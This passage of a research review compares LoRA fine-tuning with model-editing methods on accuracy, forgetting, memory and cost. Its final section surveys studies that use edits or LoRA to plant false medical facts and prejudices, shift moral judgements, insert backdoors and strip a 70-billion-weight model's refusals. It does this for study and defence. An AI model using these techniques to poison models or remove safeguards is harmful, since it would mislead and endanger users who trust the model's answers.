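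LoRA also has many variants. DoRA, one of the best known, trains the size and direction of each column of the weight matrix separately. Variants are often reported to bring large improvements. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked these claims for nine variants in *Learning Rate Matters*. The methods worked best at different learning rates, and when each used a suitable rate, they all scored within 1% to 2% of each other. Plain LoRA is therefore still a reasonable stand-in for these variants.

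### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared the two methods on Llama 2 7B, in programming and in maths. They tried two kinds of training. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used sets of questions and answers with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths. They searched for a good learning rate for each method and tested LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The best scores on standard programming and maths problems were:

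| Training | LoRA, rank 256 (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Maths, instruction tuning | 63.4 | 64.2 |

In continued pretraining on code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning on 4 billion. In instruction tuning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning, but on code it did so only at a high rank. At the more typical ranks of 16 and 64, it scored 35.8% and 41.7% after four passes through the data.

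LoRA generally did less damage to the model's other abilities than full fine-tuning did. Biderman and colleagues measured these abilities with tests of common sense and school science. After continued pretraining on code, the average score was 61.7% with rank-256 LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. After maths training, the difference was less than one percentage point. LoRA may do less damage partly because it changes the model less. The updates from full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than people normally use for LoRA.

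Thinking Machines Lab reached a conclusion more favourable to LoRA. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. On small and medium-sized supervised datasets, LoRA's loss fell as fast as that of full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first but then fell behind, and this happened later at higher ranks. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. In some tests, large batches worsened LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not fix this.

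The company sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in this result. However, its supervised findings fit those of Biderman and colleagues fairly well. Both groups found that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets but can keep up on smaller ones if the rank is high enough.

Thinking Machines Lab also calculated that LoRA takes about two thirds as much computation per training step as full fine-tuning. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning needs N² multiplications to produce the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to find the gradient for the matrix itself, for a total of 3N². LoRA still needs the first two, because the gradient has to pass through the frozen matrices. It replaces the third with about 6Nr multiplications for A and B. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA needs 67.4% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. This calculation omits the computation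 used to compare tokens with one another in the attention layers, which can be considerable for long texts.

### Different structures in the weights

Two models with the same test score can still differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. Full fine-tuning left the strongest directions mostly unchanged, while LoRA added what they call "intruder dimensions", strong new directions that resembled none of the originals.

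In Llama 2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to 256. They were absent from a maths model trained at rank 2,048, where the two LoRA matrices together have about as many parameters as the matrix they modify. This suggests that intruder dimensions come from restricting the update to a few directions.

Intruder dimensions also seem to cause some of the forgetting that LoRA does produce. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened these dimensions after training, the models became much better at predicting the kind of text they were pretrained on and lost little of what they had learned from fine-tuning. This is fairly good evidence of cause because it comes from an intervention and not only a correlation.

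In these experiments, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task. But with some choices of α and learning rate, it forgot more. It also tended to do worse when the researchers trained a model on several tasks in a row, as the intruder dimensions built up. A company that adapts the same model repeatedly can't assume that LoRA will protect the model's older abilities.

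### How much information an update has to carry

Most of these results make sense if an adapter has a limited capacity and different kinds of training use up different amounts of it. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured that capacity by training adapters to memorise random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so an adapter can only get better at predicting it by storing it. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried exactly 704 bits. On a very small model, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters on feed-forward layers held about 1.5 times as much as equally large ones on attention layers, which may help explain why adapting attention alone works badly.

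*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) used text containing facts instead of random tokens, and also found a finite capacity that grows with rank. Higher ranks stored more per weight in the random-token tests, but lower ranks could be more efficient in the tests with facts.

Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million weights and can hold at least 80 million bits. A rank-256 adapter is 16 times as large, so it could hold about 1.3 billion bits. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that ordinary training text contains around one bit of information per token. By this rough calculation, the 73-million-token code instruction set in Biderman and colleagues' comparison would fit easily in the rank-256 adapter, but the 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining would contain about 15 times as much information as it can hold.

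This calculation overestimates the capacity needed, because a model learns general patterns and doesn't have to memorise every token. By the same calculation, a rank-64 adapter has room for about 320 million bits, yet it performed much worse than full fine-tuning on the code instruction set. LoRA evidently has some trouble learning difficult material even when the adapter has enough capacity.

Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity than supervised fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab argues that when the only feedback on an answer is whether it was right, each answer gives the model about one bit of information, regardless of length. Its maths experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, which is more than enough to store that information.

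### How far the rank can go in reinforcement learning

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) takes this argument to an extreme. Its method, TinyLoRA, trains a few numbers that control fixed random combinations of each weight matrix's strongest directions, and many matrices share the same numbers. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% on a set of school maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 91% with 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

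Twenty-six bytes are probably too few to contain a method for solving maths problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They also note that they tested only maths, and that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case the result is better evidence about Qwen than about reinforcement learning in general.

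Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, found that very small updates were not enough to improve a model's maths scores. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model that already had practice in step-by-step reasoning. Its average score on six maths tests was 40.5% before training and stayed there with rank-1 LoRA. It rose to 42.5% with rank-32 LoRA, 44.9% with full fine-tuning and 46.6% with DoRA. They urge readers to stop using plain LoRA for this kind of training.

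That advice goes further than the evidence. The main comparison gave every method the same learning rate, which Lee and colleagues warn can make the wrong method look best. Several of the tests had only 30 or 40 questions, and rank 16 beat rank 32, so differences of a point or two may be noise. On a 7-billion-weight model, DoRA's lead over LoRA shrank to 0.2 points. The failure at rank 1 is harder to dismiss, although smaller models may need larger updates. Morris and colleagues found that the update needed got smaller as models grew.

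A high rank can also make training collapse. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the base version of Qwen3 8B on hard maths problems. Accuracy was between 76% and 79% at ranks from 1 to 32 and 73.1% at rank 64, but it fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. The failed adapters had concentrated their changes in a few directions, even though they had many more available. Larger batches did not prevent the collapse, and at rank 64 they caused one that had not happened with small batches.

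Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such collapse at high rank. Kazakov and Javat attributed the difference to the combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of training steps, not to a fixed limit on rank. DoRA was stable over a wider range of settings in their tests, but they ran it only up to rank 64, below the rank at which LoRA failed with the standard batch size. In practice, extra rank can be risky as well as unnecessary when the training signal is limited.

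The kind of training also affects what an adapter stores. Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning. Both versions reached about the same accuracy, but the supervised one stored roughly three times as much information about its particular training examples. They then planted random secret codes in the data for a different task. With supervised training, the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones. With reinforcement learning, it stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code and so was almost never rewarded for one.

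The experiment used a model with only half a billion weights, but the mechanism should apply more widely. Reinforcement learning of this kind strengthens answers that a model already produces some of the time, and a very small adapter may be enough for that. To learn new facts, a model needs examples that contain them and an adapter large enough to store them. So getting a model to use knowledge it already has should take a much smaller update than teaching it a new subject.

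## Which method is cheaper, and what can each be aimed at?

Model editing needs far less data than LoRA to change one fact, but it doesn't clearly need less computation. At current hardware rental prices, both cost so little that people rarely choose between them on price. The choice depends more on what they want to change, since editing suits a single fact, while LoRA can change habits, styles and skills that no list of facts would cover.

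### Data and time for a few facts

Youssef and colleagues compared how many examples each method needs to change one fact. ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN need one, and IKE, a form of in-context editing, needs 33. They report that LoRA and most other PEFT methods need hundreds or more, and that full fine-tuning needs thousands.

In one test, editing ten facts in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, took less than 7 seconds with MEND, not counting the time to train its hypernetwork, and almost 170 seconds with MEMIT. MEMIT is slower because it searches for an output vector for every fact. *Learning to Edit* (2024) reports 9 seconds for MEND and 150 for MEMIT in a similar test.

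The time MEMIT takes grows almost in proportion to the number of facts edited. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that editing Llama 2 7B took 4 minutes 30 seconds for 10 facts and 40 minutes 14 seconds for 100, or 24 to 27 seconds per fact. *EtCon* (2025) measured less than 8 seconds per fact on a Qwen model of about the same size, so test conditions alone can make a threefold difference in editing time.

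Youssef and colleagues give no comparable time for LoRA, but other tests suggest that fine-tuning can be just as quick. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) timed ordinary fine-tuning at 63 seconds for ten facts in Llama 3 8B.

The most useful direct comparison is *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten methods on three code-writing models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights. Each edit taught a model to replace an obsolete programming command with the current one, and every method ran on the same type of GPU, the graphics chip that does most AI computing. ROME averaged 7.6 seconds per edit, and PMET, another locate-and-edit method, averaged 21.2. AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that gives more trainable weights to the layers that matter most, averaged 4.8 seconds, training 30 times on a single example for each edit.

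The "hundreds or more" in the comparison by Youssef and colleagues is therefore the number usually needed to adapt a model to a task, not the minimum needed to change one fact. Their table compares editing a single fact with general adaptation, which makes editing look better than it would if both methods were tested on the same change.

LoRA isn't always the fastest method. *MultiMedEdit* (2025) tested editing methods on medical questions about images and found that LoRA was among the slow ones and used the most memory.

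### Memory

Fine-tuning has to hold in memory the weights, a gradient for every trained weight, the optimiser's running averages of those gradients, and the intermediate results of the calculation. Mao and colleagues cite a test on Llama 2 7B in which full fine-tuning needed about 60 GB of memory and LoRA about 23 GB. LoRA saved roughly 25 GB on the optimiser and 14 GB on gradients, and its own matrices added about 2 GB.

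With LoRA, the frozen weights take up most of the remaining memory, so quantising them makes a large difference. At 8 bits, 70 billion weights take 70 GB, and at 4 bits they take 35 GB. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) says that training a model of that size requires around 70 to 80 GB at 8 bits and at least 35 GB at 4 bits. These figures are close to the minimum, since they leave little room for anything except the weights. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of financial language models, measured about 43 GB for Llama 3 70B at 4 bits.

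*ModuLoRA* (2023) shows how far compression can go. For a 65-billion-weight model, LoRA needed 360 GB at full precision, 37 GB at 4 bits and 22 GB at 2 bits. The last figure fits on a 24 GB consumer GPU, but the test used one short text at a time, and longer texts or larger batches need more. Smaller models fit easily. *AQLoRA* (2026) measured 10.0 GiB for QLoRA on a 7-billion-weight model and 12.4 GiB on a 14-billion-weight one. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.)

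Reinforcement learning needs extra GPU memory because the model also has to generate answers during training. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 4-bit Qwen model with 30 billion weights takes up about 18 GB, which leaves plenty of room on an 80 GB GPU. But the software builds the 4-bit version from the 16-bit weights, so loading the model briefly takes about 80 GB of disk space and system memory.

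Editing offers no comparable memory saving. To find the output vector for a fact, the editor has to pass gradients back through part of the model, which requires a GPU that can hold the model and do that calculation. In Lin and colleagues' tests, MEMIT used 10.1 GB of memory on average and AlphaEdit used 17.2 GB, while the LoRA methods used around 11.8 GB.

### The hidden cost of setting up an edit

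The editing times above exclude the time needed to estimate C, a matrix that summarises the keys already stored in a layer. ROME and MEMIT both need C before they can edit, and MEMIT's developers estimated it by running about 44 million tokens of Wikipedia text through the model for each layer they edited. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* that this takes about 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 hours for Llama 2 7B on one A6000, a GPU with 48 GB of memory.

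Most of that work is unnecessary. The update formula inverts a sum of key-times-key matrices, which is possible only if the sum includes as many independent keys as there are numbers in each key. For the two-number keys in the earlier example, two independent keys are enough. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 numbers each, so the minimum is about 16,000 tokens rather than 44 million.

Gupta and colleagues found that doing only the minimum amount of calculation made edits worse, but doing twice the minimum gave nearly the same results as the full calculation on GPT-J. Llama 2 7B needed ten times the minimum for reliable edits, or about 0.25% of the original amount. If the time falls in proportion, it would drop from 40 hours to about 6 minutes. They tested single edits and batches, but not long sequences of edits or the model's general abilities.

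AlphaEdit also needs long preparation before it can edit a model. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports 10.8 hours of preparation, then 196 seconds for every 100 edits. FisherEdit's own method estimates which weights matter from 1,000 exam questions instead of 100,000 Wikipedia samples. This cut preparation to 17.7 minutes but raised editing time to 213 seconds per 100 edits.

MEND's speed also depends on training a hypernetwork beforehand, which took over 7 hours and more than 60 GB of memory in *Editing Large Language Models* (2023). Published speed comparisons often omit this kind of set-up. *LOKI* (2026) states that its times for MEMIT and AlphaEdit exclude set-up, and that including it would make both look much slower.

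However, the set-up needs to be done just once for each model, because C depends only on the original model and the sample text. One person can calculate C and share it with everyone who edits that model.

### Two jobs at current prices

Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists an A6000 at $0.69 an hour, an 80 GB A100 at $2.09 and an 80 GB H100 at $2.89. Prices vary between providers and from month to month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals in mid-October 2026 and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

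Suppose a tourist office wants a 7-billion-weight model to name the new directors of ten museums. MEMIT makes the edits in 170 seconds, which costs $0.03 on an A6000. The short set-up adds $0.07, for a total of $0.10. With the original 40-hour set-up, the total is $27.63.

Suppose the clinic from the first example wants notes in its own format. QLoRA on a model of this size fits on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB consumer GPU that Runpod rents at $0.50 an hour, so even a ten-hour run would cost $5. Fine-tuning a very large model can still cost only tens of dollars. Dettmers and colleagues trained their best chatbot, with 65 billion weights, for 24 hours on a single GPU, which would cost $16.56 at the A6000 price. A 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits needs an 80 GB GPU, and 24 hours on an A100 would cost $50.16.

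People's time costs more than any of this. If the clinic collects 300 notes and a doctor spends two minutes checking each one, the checking takes ten hours. Listing ten museum directors for an edit takes a few minutes. Editing saves mainly on data preparation, and it saves less if the examples already exist or another model can write them. Lermen and colleagues had a model write their examples and spent less than $200 on the data and the GPU together.

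### Where the ranking changes

Editing gets more expensive with every fact, while one LoRA run can cover many. If an edit has a set-up time S and takes t per fact, and the LoRA run takes F in total, the two take equally long when the number of facts is:

n = (F − S) / t

The table applies this to one-hour and ten-hour LoRA runs, using the MEMIT time from Youssef and colleagues and the set-up times given above. It assumes every GPU costs the same per hour.

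| Editing method | Set-up | Time per fact | Facts at which a 1-hour LoRA run becomes cheaper | Facts at which a 10-hour run becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, original set-up | 40 hours | 17 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| MEMIT, short set-up | 6 minutes | 17 seconds | about 190 | about 2,100 |
| AlphaEdit | 10.8 hours | 2.0 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| FisherEdit | 17.7 minutes | 2.1 seconds | about 1,200 | about 16,400 |

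These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the times come from different models and machines, and a LoRA run would also have to be longer with more facts. But they show that which method is faster depends far more on the set-up than on the speed of each edit. Someone who already has C for a model can edit a handful of facts in less time than an hour-long adapter training run, but probably not thousands.

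The same calculation can compare editing methods. Including its 7 hours of training, MEND would become faster overall than MEMIT with the short set-up after about 1,500 facts. That assumes MEND's edits work, and at that scale they often don't. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tried 1,000 and 10,000 MEND edits on four models. In every case, fewer than 1% of the CounterFact edits succeeded. On zsRE, the success rate for Llama 2 was 71% for 1,000 facts and 53% for 10,000.

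Failed edits increase the average time needed for each successful one. In the same study, MEMIT's success rate on zsRE facts in Llama 2 fell from 86% for 100 facts to 49% for 10,000. At 17 seconds per attempt, the lower rate means about 35 seconds per successful edit. AlphaEdit's success rate fell less, from 93% to 84%. But after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, fine-tuning the model with LoRA on an unrelated task cut their success rate from 93% to 50%. A company that uses both methods should therefore fine-tune first and edit afterwards, because it may otherwise have to redo many of the edits.

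Cost per fact also doesn't measure what a user can do with the fact. Gao and colleagues found that edited models could recite new facts but almost never used them as a step towards another answer. An editor who wanted the model to handle 20 consequences of each new fact might have to edit every consequence separately, so the 190 edits in the table would cover only nine facts. *EtCon* tries to make the model use new facts reliably by adding about an hour of reinforcement learning after the edits. That is about as long as the LoRA run that editing was meant to avoid.

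Cost per fact is the wrong unit for anything other than facts. The clinic's $5 adapter, for example, affects every note the model writes afterwards. A fairer comparison would use the cost of a finished behaviour, tested on examples the model hasn't seen, but none of these timing studies makes that comparison across both methods.

### Running costs, skill and traces

Youssef and colleagues say editing has the advantage of adding no weights and not slowing the model down, but the same is true of a merged LoRA adapter.

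By contrast, putting a new fact in the prompt takes almost no work at first, but the model has to process the extra text with every question. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found this trade-off across many methods. Changing the weights took the most time per edit, while methods that look facts up generally made each answer slower. For the tourist office, adding a line to the prompt for each museum may well be the best solution.

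Neither method takes much skill. *EasyEdit* (2023) is a software library that lets a user edit a model in a few lines of code by choosing a method, loading a settings file and supplying the fact with its new answer. Youssef and colleagues argue that such tools put editing within reach of people with limited programming ability. LoRA is also within their reach, because hosted services run the training and customers only upload examples.

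Noticing when a change has gone wrong is harder. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, plain LoRA produced the right command only 24.0% of the time, compared with 98.1% for AdaLoRA, and the model kept its old answer on just 5.5% of unrelated prompts. A score that low on unrelated prompts looks more like the result of a training run that broke the model than a limit of the method. Lin and colleagues gave both methods the same learning rate, but Lee and colleagues found that each variant needs its own. Lin and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that LoRA wastes capacity by treating all layers alike.

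The methods also differ in how much of the model they alter. Youssef and colleagues report that ROME changes at most 1% of the weights and MEMIT up to 3.4%. A LoRA adapter is a small file, but merging it into the model can change every weight in the matrices it was trained for. Someone with a copy of the original model could detect either kind of change by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Without the original, they can't make this comparison, and a low share of altered weights is only one of several things that could make a change hard to find.

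### What each method can reach

The table compares six kinds of target, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Target | Method that reaches it | Precision | Side effects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact | Locate-and-edit, if the fact links a subject to an object | High for direct questions, lower for reworded ones | Usually small for one edit, but they build up over thousands | Strong for simple facts; poor results on code in Lin and colleagues |
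| A cluster of related beliefs | Fine-tuning on questions that use the new facts | Fairly good on multi-step questions | Few measurements | Thin: mainly Gao and colleagues |
| A disposition, such as refusing | LoRA | Low: the change spreads beyond the examples | General test scores can stay the same | Strong for refusals: Lermen and colleagues |
| A style or persona | LoRA | Broad: it affects most answers | Refusals may weaken | Indirect: chatbot ratings in Dettmers and colleagues |
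| A body of knowledge | Full fine-tuning, or high-rank LoRA for smaller datasets | Broad | Forgetting, usually less with LoRA | Good for code and maths: Biderman and colleagues |
| A multi-step skill | LoRA with reinforcement learning, if the model already has the basics | Good where software can check answers | Training can collapse at high rank | Good for maths, little elsewhere |

Even for single facts, the best method depends on the kind of fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared editing with fine-tuning that had a similarly small effect on other knowledge. On CounterFact, the fine-tuned model nearly always gave the new answer to the original prompt but often failed to give it when the prompt was reworded. The edited model gave the new answer to reworded prompts much more often.

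Lin and colleagues found the reverse for programming commands. On Qwen2.5-Coder, MEMIT raised the share of correct commands only from 2.7% to 6.5%. The lines of code before a command don't contain the kind of subject that methods like MEMIT need, so there is no clear key to edit. AdaLoRA reached 98.1%, and 71.4% when the same command appeared in quite different code.

But AdaLoRA was far less precise. It cut the share of unrelated prompts on which the model gave its usual command from 99.3% to 49.2%. Lin and colleagues kept 88.1% of the unrelated answers, without losing accuracy on the target, by identifying the layers that mattered for all commands and leaving them unchanged. Fine-tuning can thus gain some of the precision of editing by choosing which layers to train, although this has been tested only for code and small models.

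Clusters of beliefs are the least studied target. If a museum moves to another city, for example, its address, its nearest station and the answer to "What can I see in Lyon?" all change. *EVEDIT* (2024) tested edits based on whole events like this instead of isolated facts. Calculating the edits took about 12 hours with ROME and PMET and 24 with MEMIT, while fine-tuning took less than two. The comparison is loose, because the editing methods and fine-tuning ran on different hardware and the editing times include many repeated runs. In Gao and colleagues' multi-step test, which is more informative, fine-tuning far outscored the locate-and-edit methods.

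LoRA's lack of precision is useful for changing a model's dispositions. Nobody could list every request a model might refuse, but training an adapter doesn't require such a list. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to cut a 70-billion-weight model's refusals to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests, and the effect extended to a category missing from their training data. The model's scores on two general tests barely changed. Edits can also shift a disposition. Youssef and colleagues cite experiments in which editing one unethical answer into a model made it less safe on other topics. By the field's own standards, an edit that spreads so far beyond its target is imprecise.

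After a day of training, Dettmers and colleagues' chatbot reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's level on a 2023 benchmark of conversation quality. This shows that a small adapter can change how a model answers across many subjects, but the evidence on style is indirect because the benchmark didn't test whether the model could maintain a particular persona.

Editing is a poor substitute for training when the target is a body of knowledge. AlphaEdit's 84% success rate on 10,000 facts is respectable, but a model can give 10,000 separate answers without knowing the subject. Editing is even less suited to multi-step skills, because no single answer would teach a model to plan a proof or debug a program.

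## How can model editing be turned to harm?

The same editing method that updates a model to name a museum's new director can also make it give false medical information. Researchers have shown that edits can plant false facts and prejudices, insert backdoors and weaken refusals. How much this matters depends on whether the changes keep working in ordinary use and whether an attacker could get the same result more easily another way.

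### False facts

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024; final version in the AAAI proceedings, March 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues tested model editing as an attack on five open models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama 3, Alpaca, Vicuna and two versions of Mistral. They compared ROME, fine-tuning a single layer, and in-context editing, which puts the false claim in the prompt. Some claims were common-sense falsehoods, such as that vaccines contain microchips, while others were obscure and used specialist terms from fields such as geology and medicine.

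Each claim came with a direct question, a reworded one and one that tested an implication, for example by asking about immunisations instead of vaccines. Before editing, the models gave the false answer to at most 5% of the direct questions. After editing, the average rates across the five models were:

| Method | Common-sense, direct (%) | Common-sense, implication (%) | Obscure, direct (%) | Obscure, implication (%) |
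|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 73.6 | 50.4 | 65.2 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 60.2 | 48.6 | 50.6 | 31.6 |
| In-context editing | 92.2 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 53.4 |

Results varied widely between models. On direct questions about common-sense claims, ROME succeeded 45% of the time on Alpaca and 90% on Llama 3. Chen and colleagues conclude that common-sense falsehoods are easier to plant than obscure ones. With ROME, this holds mainly for questions about what the falsehoods imply. On direct questions the gap is small, and obscure falsehoods were slightly easier to plant in Alpaca and Vicuna.

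In-context editing worked best, but it doesn't change the weights, so it is useful only to someone who controls the prompt, such as a chatbot's operator.

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) used a ROME-style update that changed about 1.1% of a model's weights to test 1,025 false biomedical statements. The false completions became much more likely, even when the prompt was reworded. The edits did not change perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. In a second test, they wrote a false statement for each of 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited Llama 3 8B gave a different answer from the original model 36.0% of the time, which is a high rate for a medical tool, though nearly two thirds of the answers stayed the same.

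### Whether the model believes it

Han and colleagues argue that the edited model incorporates the planted false statement into its "internal knowledge graph" rather than just repeating it. Their evidence is that the model's text on related topics became more similar to the statement, but this would also happen if the model just kept repeating it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used harder tests in *Believe It or Not*. In one example, they tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat 450°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake, instead of 350°F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and had a second model argue with it over four turns.

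Across 24 false facts, AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly all of these tests. It often planted one aspect of a fact without the rest, and writing more versions of each edit didn't consistently help. LoRA training on generated documents that presented the false fact as true often succeeded, although the resulting beliefs were fragile when they contradicted basic science. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, because Slocum and colleagues had to cut stories several paragraphs long into single-sentence edits. An attacker who only wants one wrong answer to one question doesn't need the model to hold a coherent belief.

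Planting even one wrong answer in a model is harder than the standard scores suggest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual editing tests with more realistic ones, making each edit separately on a fresh copy of Llama 2 7B. On QAEdit, a set of question-answering edits, the success rate of the editing method ROME fell from 95.5% on the usual test to 58.5% on the more realistic one, and that of another method, MEMIT, fell from 92.9% to 55.2%. On reworded questions, ROME's success rate was 41.1%.

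*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that many successful edits are shortcuts. It notes that standard tests contain no negative examples, so a model can score well by producing the new answer whenever the subject comes up. For example, a model edited to put the Space Needle in Paris might also output "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is not. The paper compares this to an adversarial attack, which forces a particular output without changing what the model understands. The shortcut may be enough for an attacker, but it also makes the planted fact easier to expose through follow-up questions.

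### Bias, moral judgement and refusals

Chen and colleagues also planted prejudiced sentences, including one that linked poor performance in maths to women. They then described a girl and a boy joining a maths class and asked the model which was the poor performer. The description didn't say, so the only fair answer was that nobody could tell. With ROME, the share of answers matching the planted prejudice rose from 44% to 92% on Llama 3 and from 20% to 96% on Vicuna. Vicuna's share was only 24% when they reworded the question. All the gender scores are multiples of four, so the test probably contained just 25 sentences.

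More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that editing one type of bias into a model can also increase other types, which they call a "catastrophic" loss of fairness. They edited single biased sentences into Llama 3 and measured bias on a separate set of questions, averaging the results over five sentences for each type of bias. After a ROME edit about gender, biased answers increased for gender and also for race, religion and sexual orientation. Fine-tuning had similar effects, while in-context editing had much smaller ones.

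Part of the effect could come from the edited model guessing more often, rather than from prejudice spreading. Each edit replaced the answer "unknown" with the name of a group, and the bias score counted any answer that named a person or group as biased. A model that had only become more likely to guess would therefore score as more prejudiced on every topic, even if its guesses favoured no group. Either way, the edited model treats people less fairly than the original, but the two problems would need different repairs.

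Edits can also change moral judgements. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,001 moral scenarios and edited either the action a model would choose or its verdict on an action. ROME and a form of fine-tuning worked well both towards kindness and towards harm. A single edit also changed how often the model judged other scenarios correctly. Questions of justice and virtue were the easiest to shift, and questions of duty were harder.

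Huang and colleagues also tested 20 commercial models. They couldn't change these models' weights, so they put the edits in the prompt. The models accepted benevolent edits far more readily than malicious ones, and newer models such as Claude 3.7 and o3 resisted better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. This is evidence that safety training helps against hostile prompts, but it doesn't show how well the same models would withstand an insider who edited their weights.

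Published work cited by Youssef and colleagues shows that editing can insert backdoors into language models. Other experiments, including one by Han and colleagues, show that directly changing a model's weights can remove many of its refusals.

### False facts in longer reasoning

A planted fact could do more damage if the model used it to reach other conclusions. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark from May 2026, assembled 6,863 cases of misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour from four earlier datasets. Many of the misinformation cases require several steps, such as finding the country a person comes from and then naming its head of state. The results for misinformation on Llama 3 8B were:

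| Method | Planted answer to a direct question (%) | Planted answer to a related question (%) | Unrelated answers preserved (%) | Multi-step accuracy, before and after editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.1 | 58.4 | 41.7 | 15.6 → 21.0 |
| MEMIT | 72.1 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 15.0 → 16.1 |
| IKE (in the prompt) | 60.3 | 51.5 | 64.1 | 13.8 → 30.1 |
| WISE (separate memory) | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 13.3 → 47.9 |

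ROME made the model repeat almost every planted fact, but the model rarely used those facts correctly to answer multi-step questions. Even the multi-step scores are generous, because Mao and colleagues counted a case as correct if the model got any one of several phrasings right. Gao and colleagues found that models also had trouble reasoning from harmless updates, so this weakness limits both attackers and honest editors.

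WISE did only slightly better than ROME on direct questions but much better on the other three measures. However, an attacker using WISE would have to distribute its separate memory with the model, and a careful recipient might ask what the memory was for.

Mao and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, using only edits placed in the prompt. With the best prompting method, GPT-4 reached 69.5% on multi-step questions and DeepSeek-R1 70.1%. With all 3,000 sets of edits loaded at once, DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 46.0%. They conclude that advanced models can be highly vulnerable to malicious edits. But a model that reasons well from the facts in its prompt will do so whether or not they are true, and honest corrections rely on the same ability.

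Another result suggests that models are more likely to carry plausible falsehoods than absurd ones into multi-step reasoning. ROME's multi-step accuracy on Llama 3 was 45.6% for edits that reflected real changes in the world, compared with 21.0% for invented facts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because 76% of the questions about real changes had only two steps, compared with 38% of those about invented facts. Slocum and colleagues also found that plausible facts were easier to implant, so the pattern is probably real even if these figures exaggerate it.

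### Falsehoods that spread between agents

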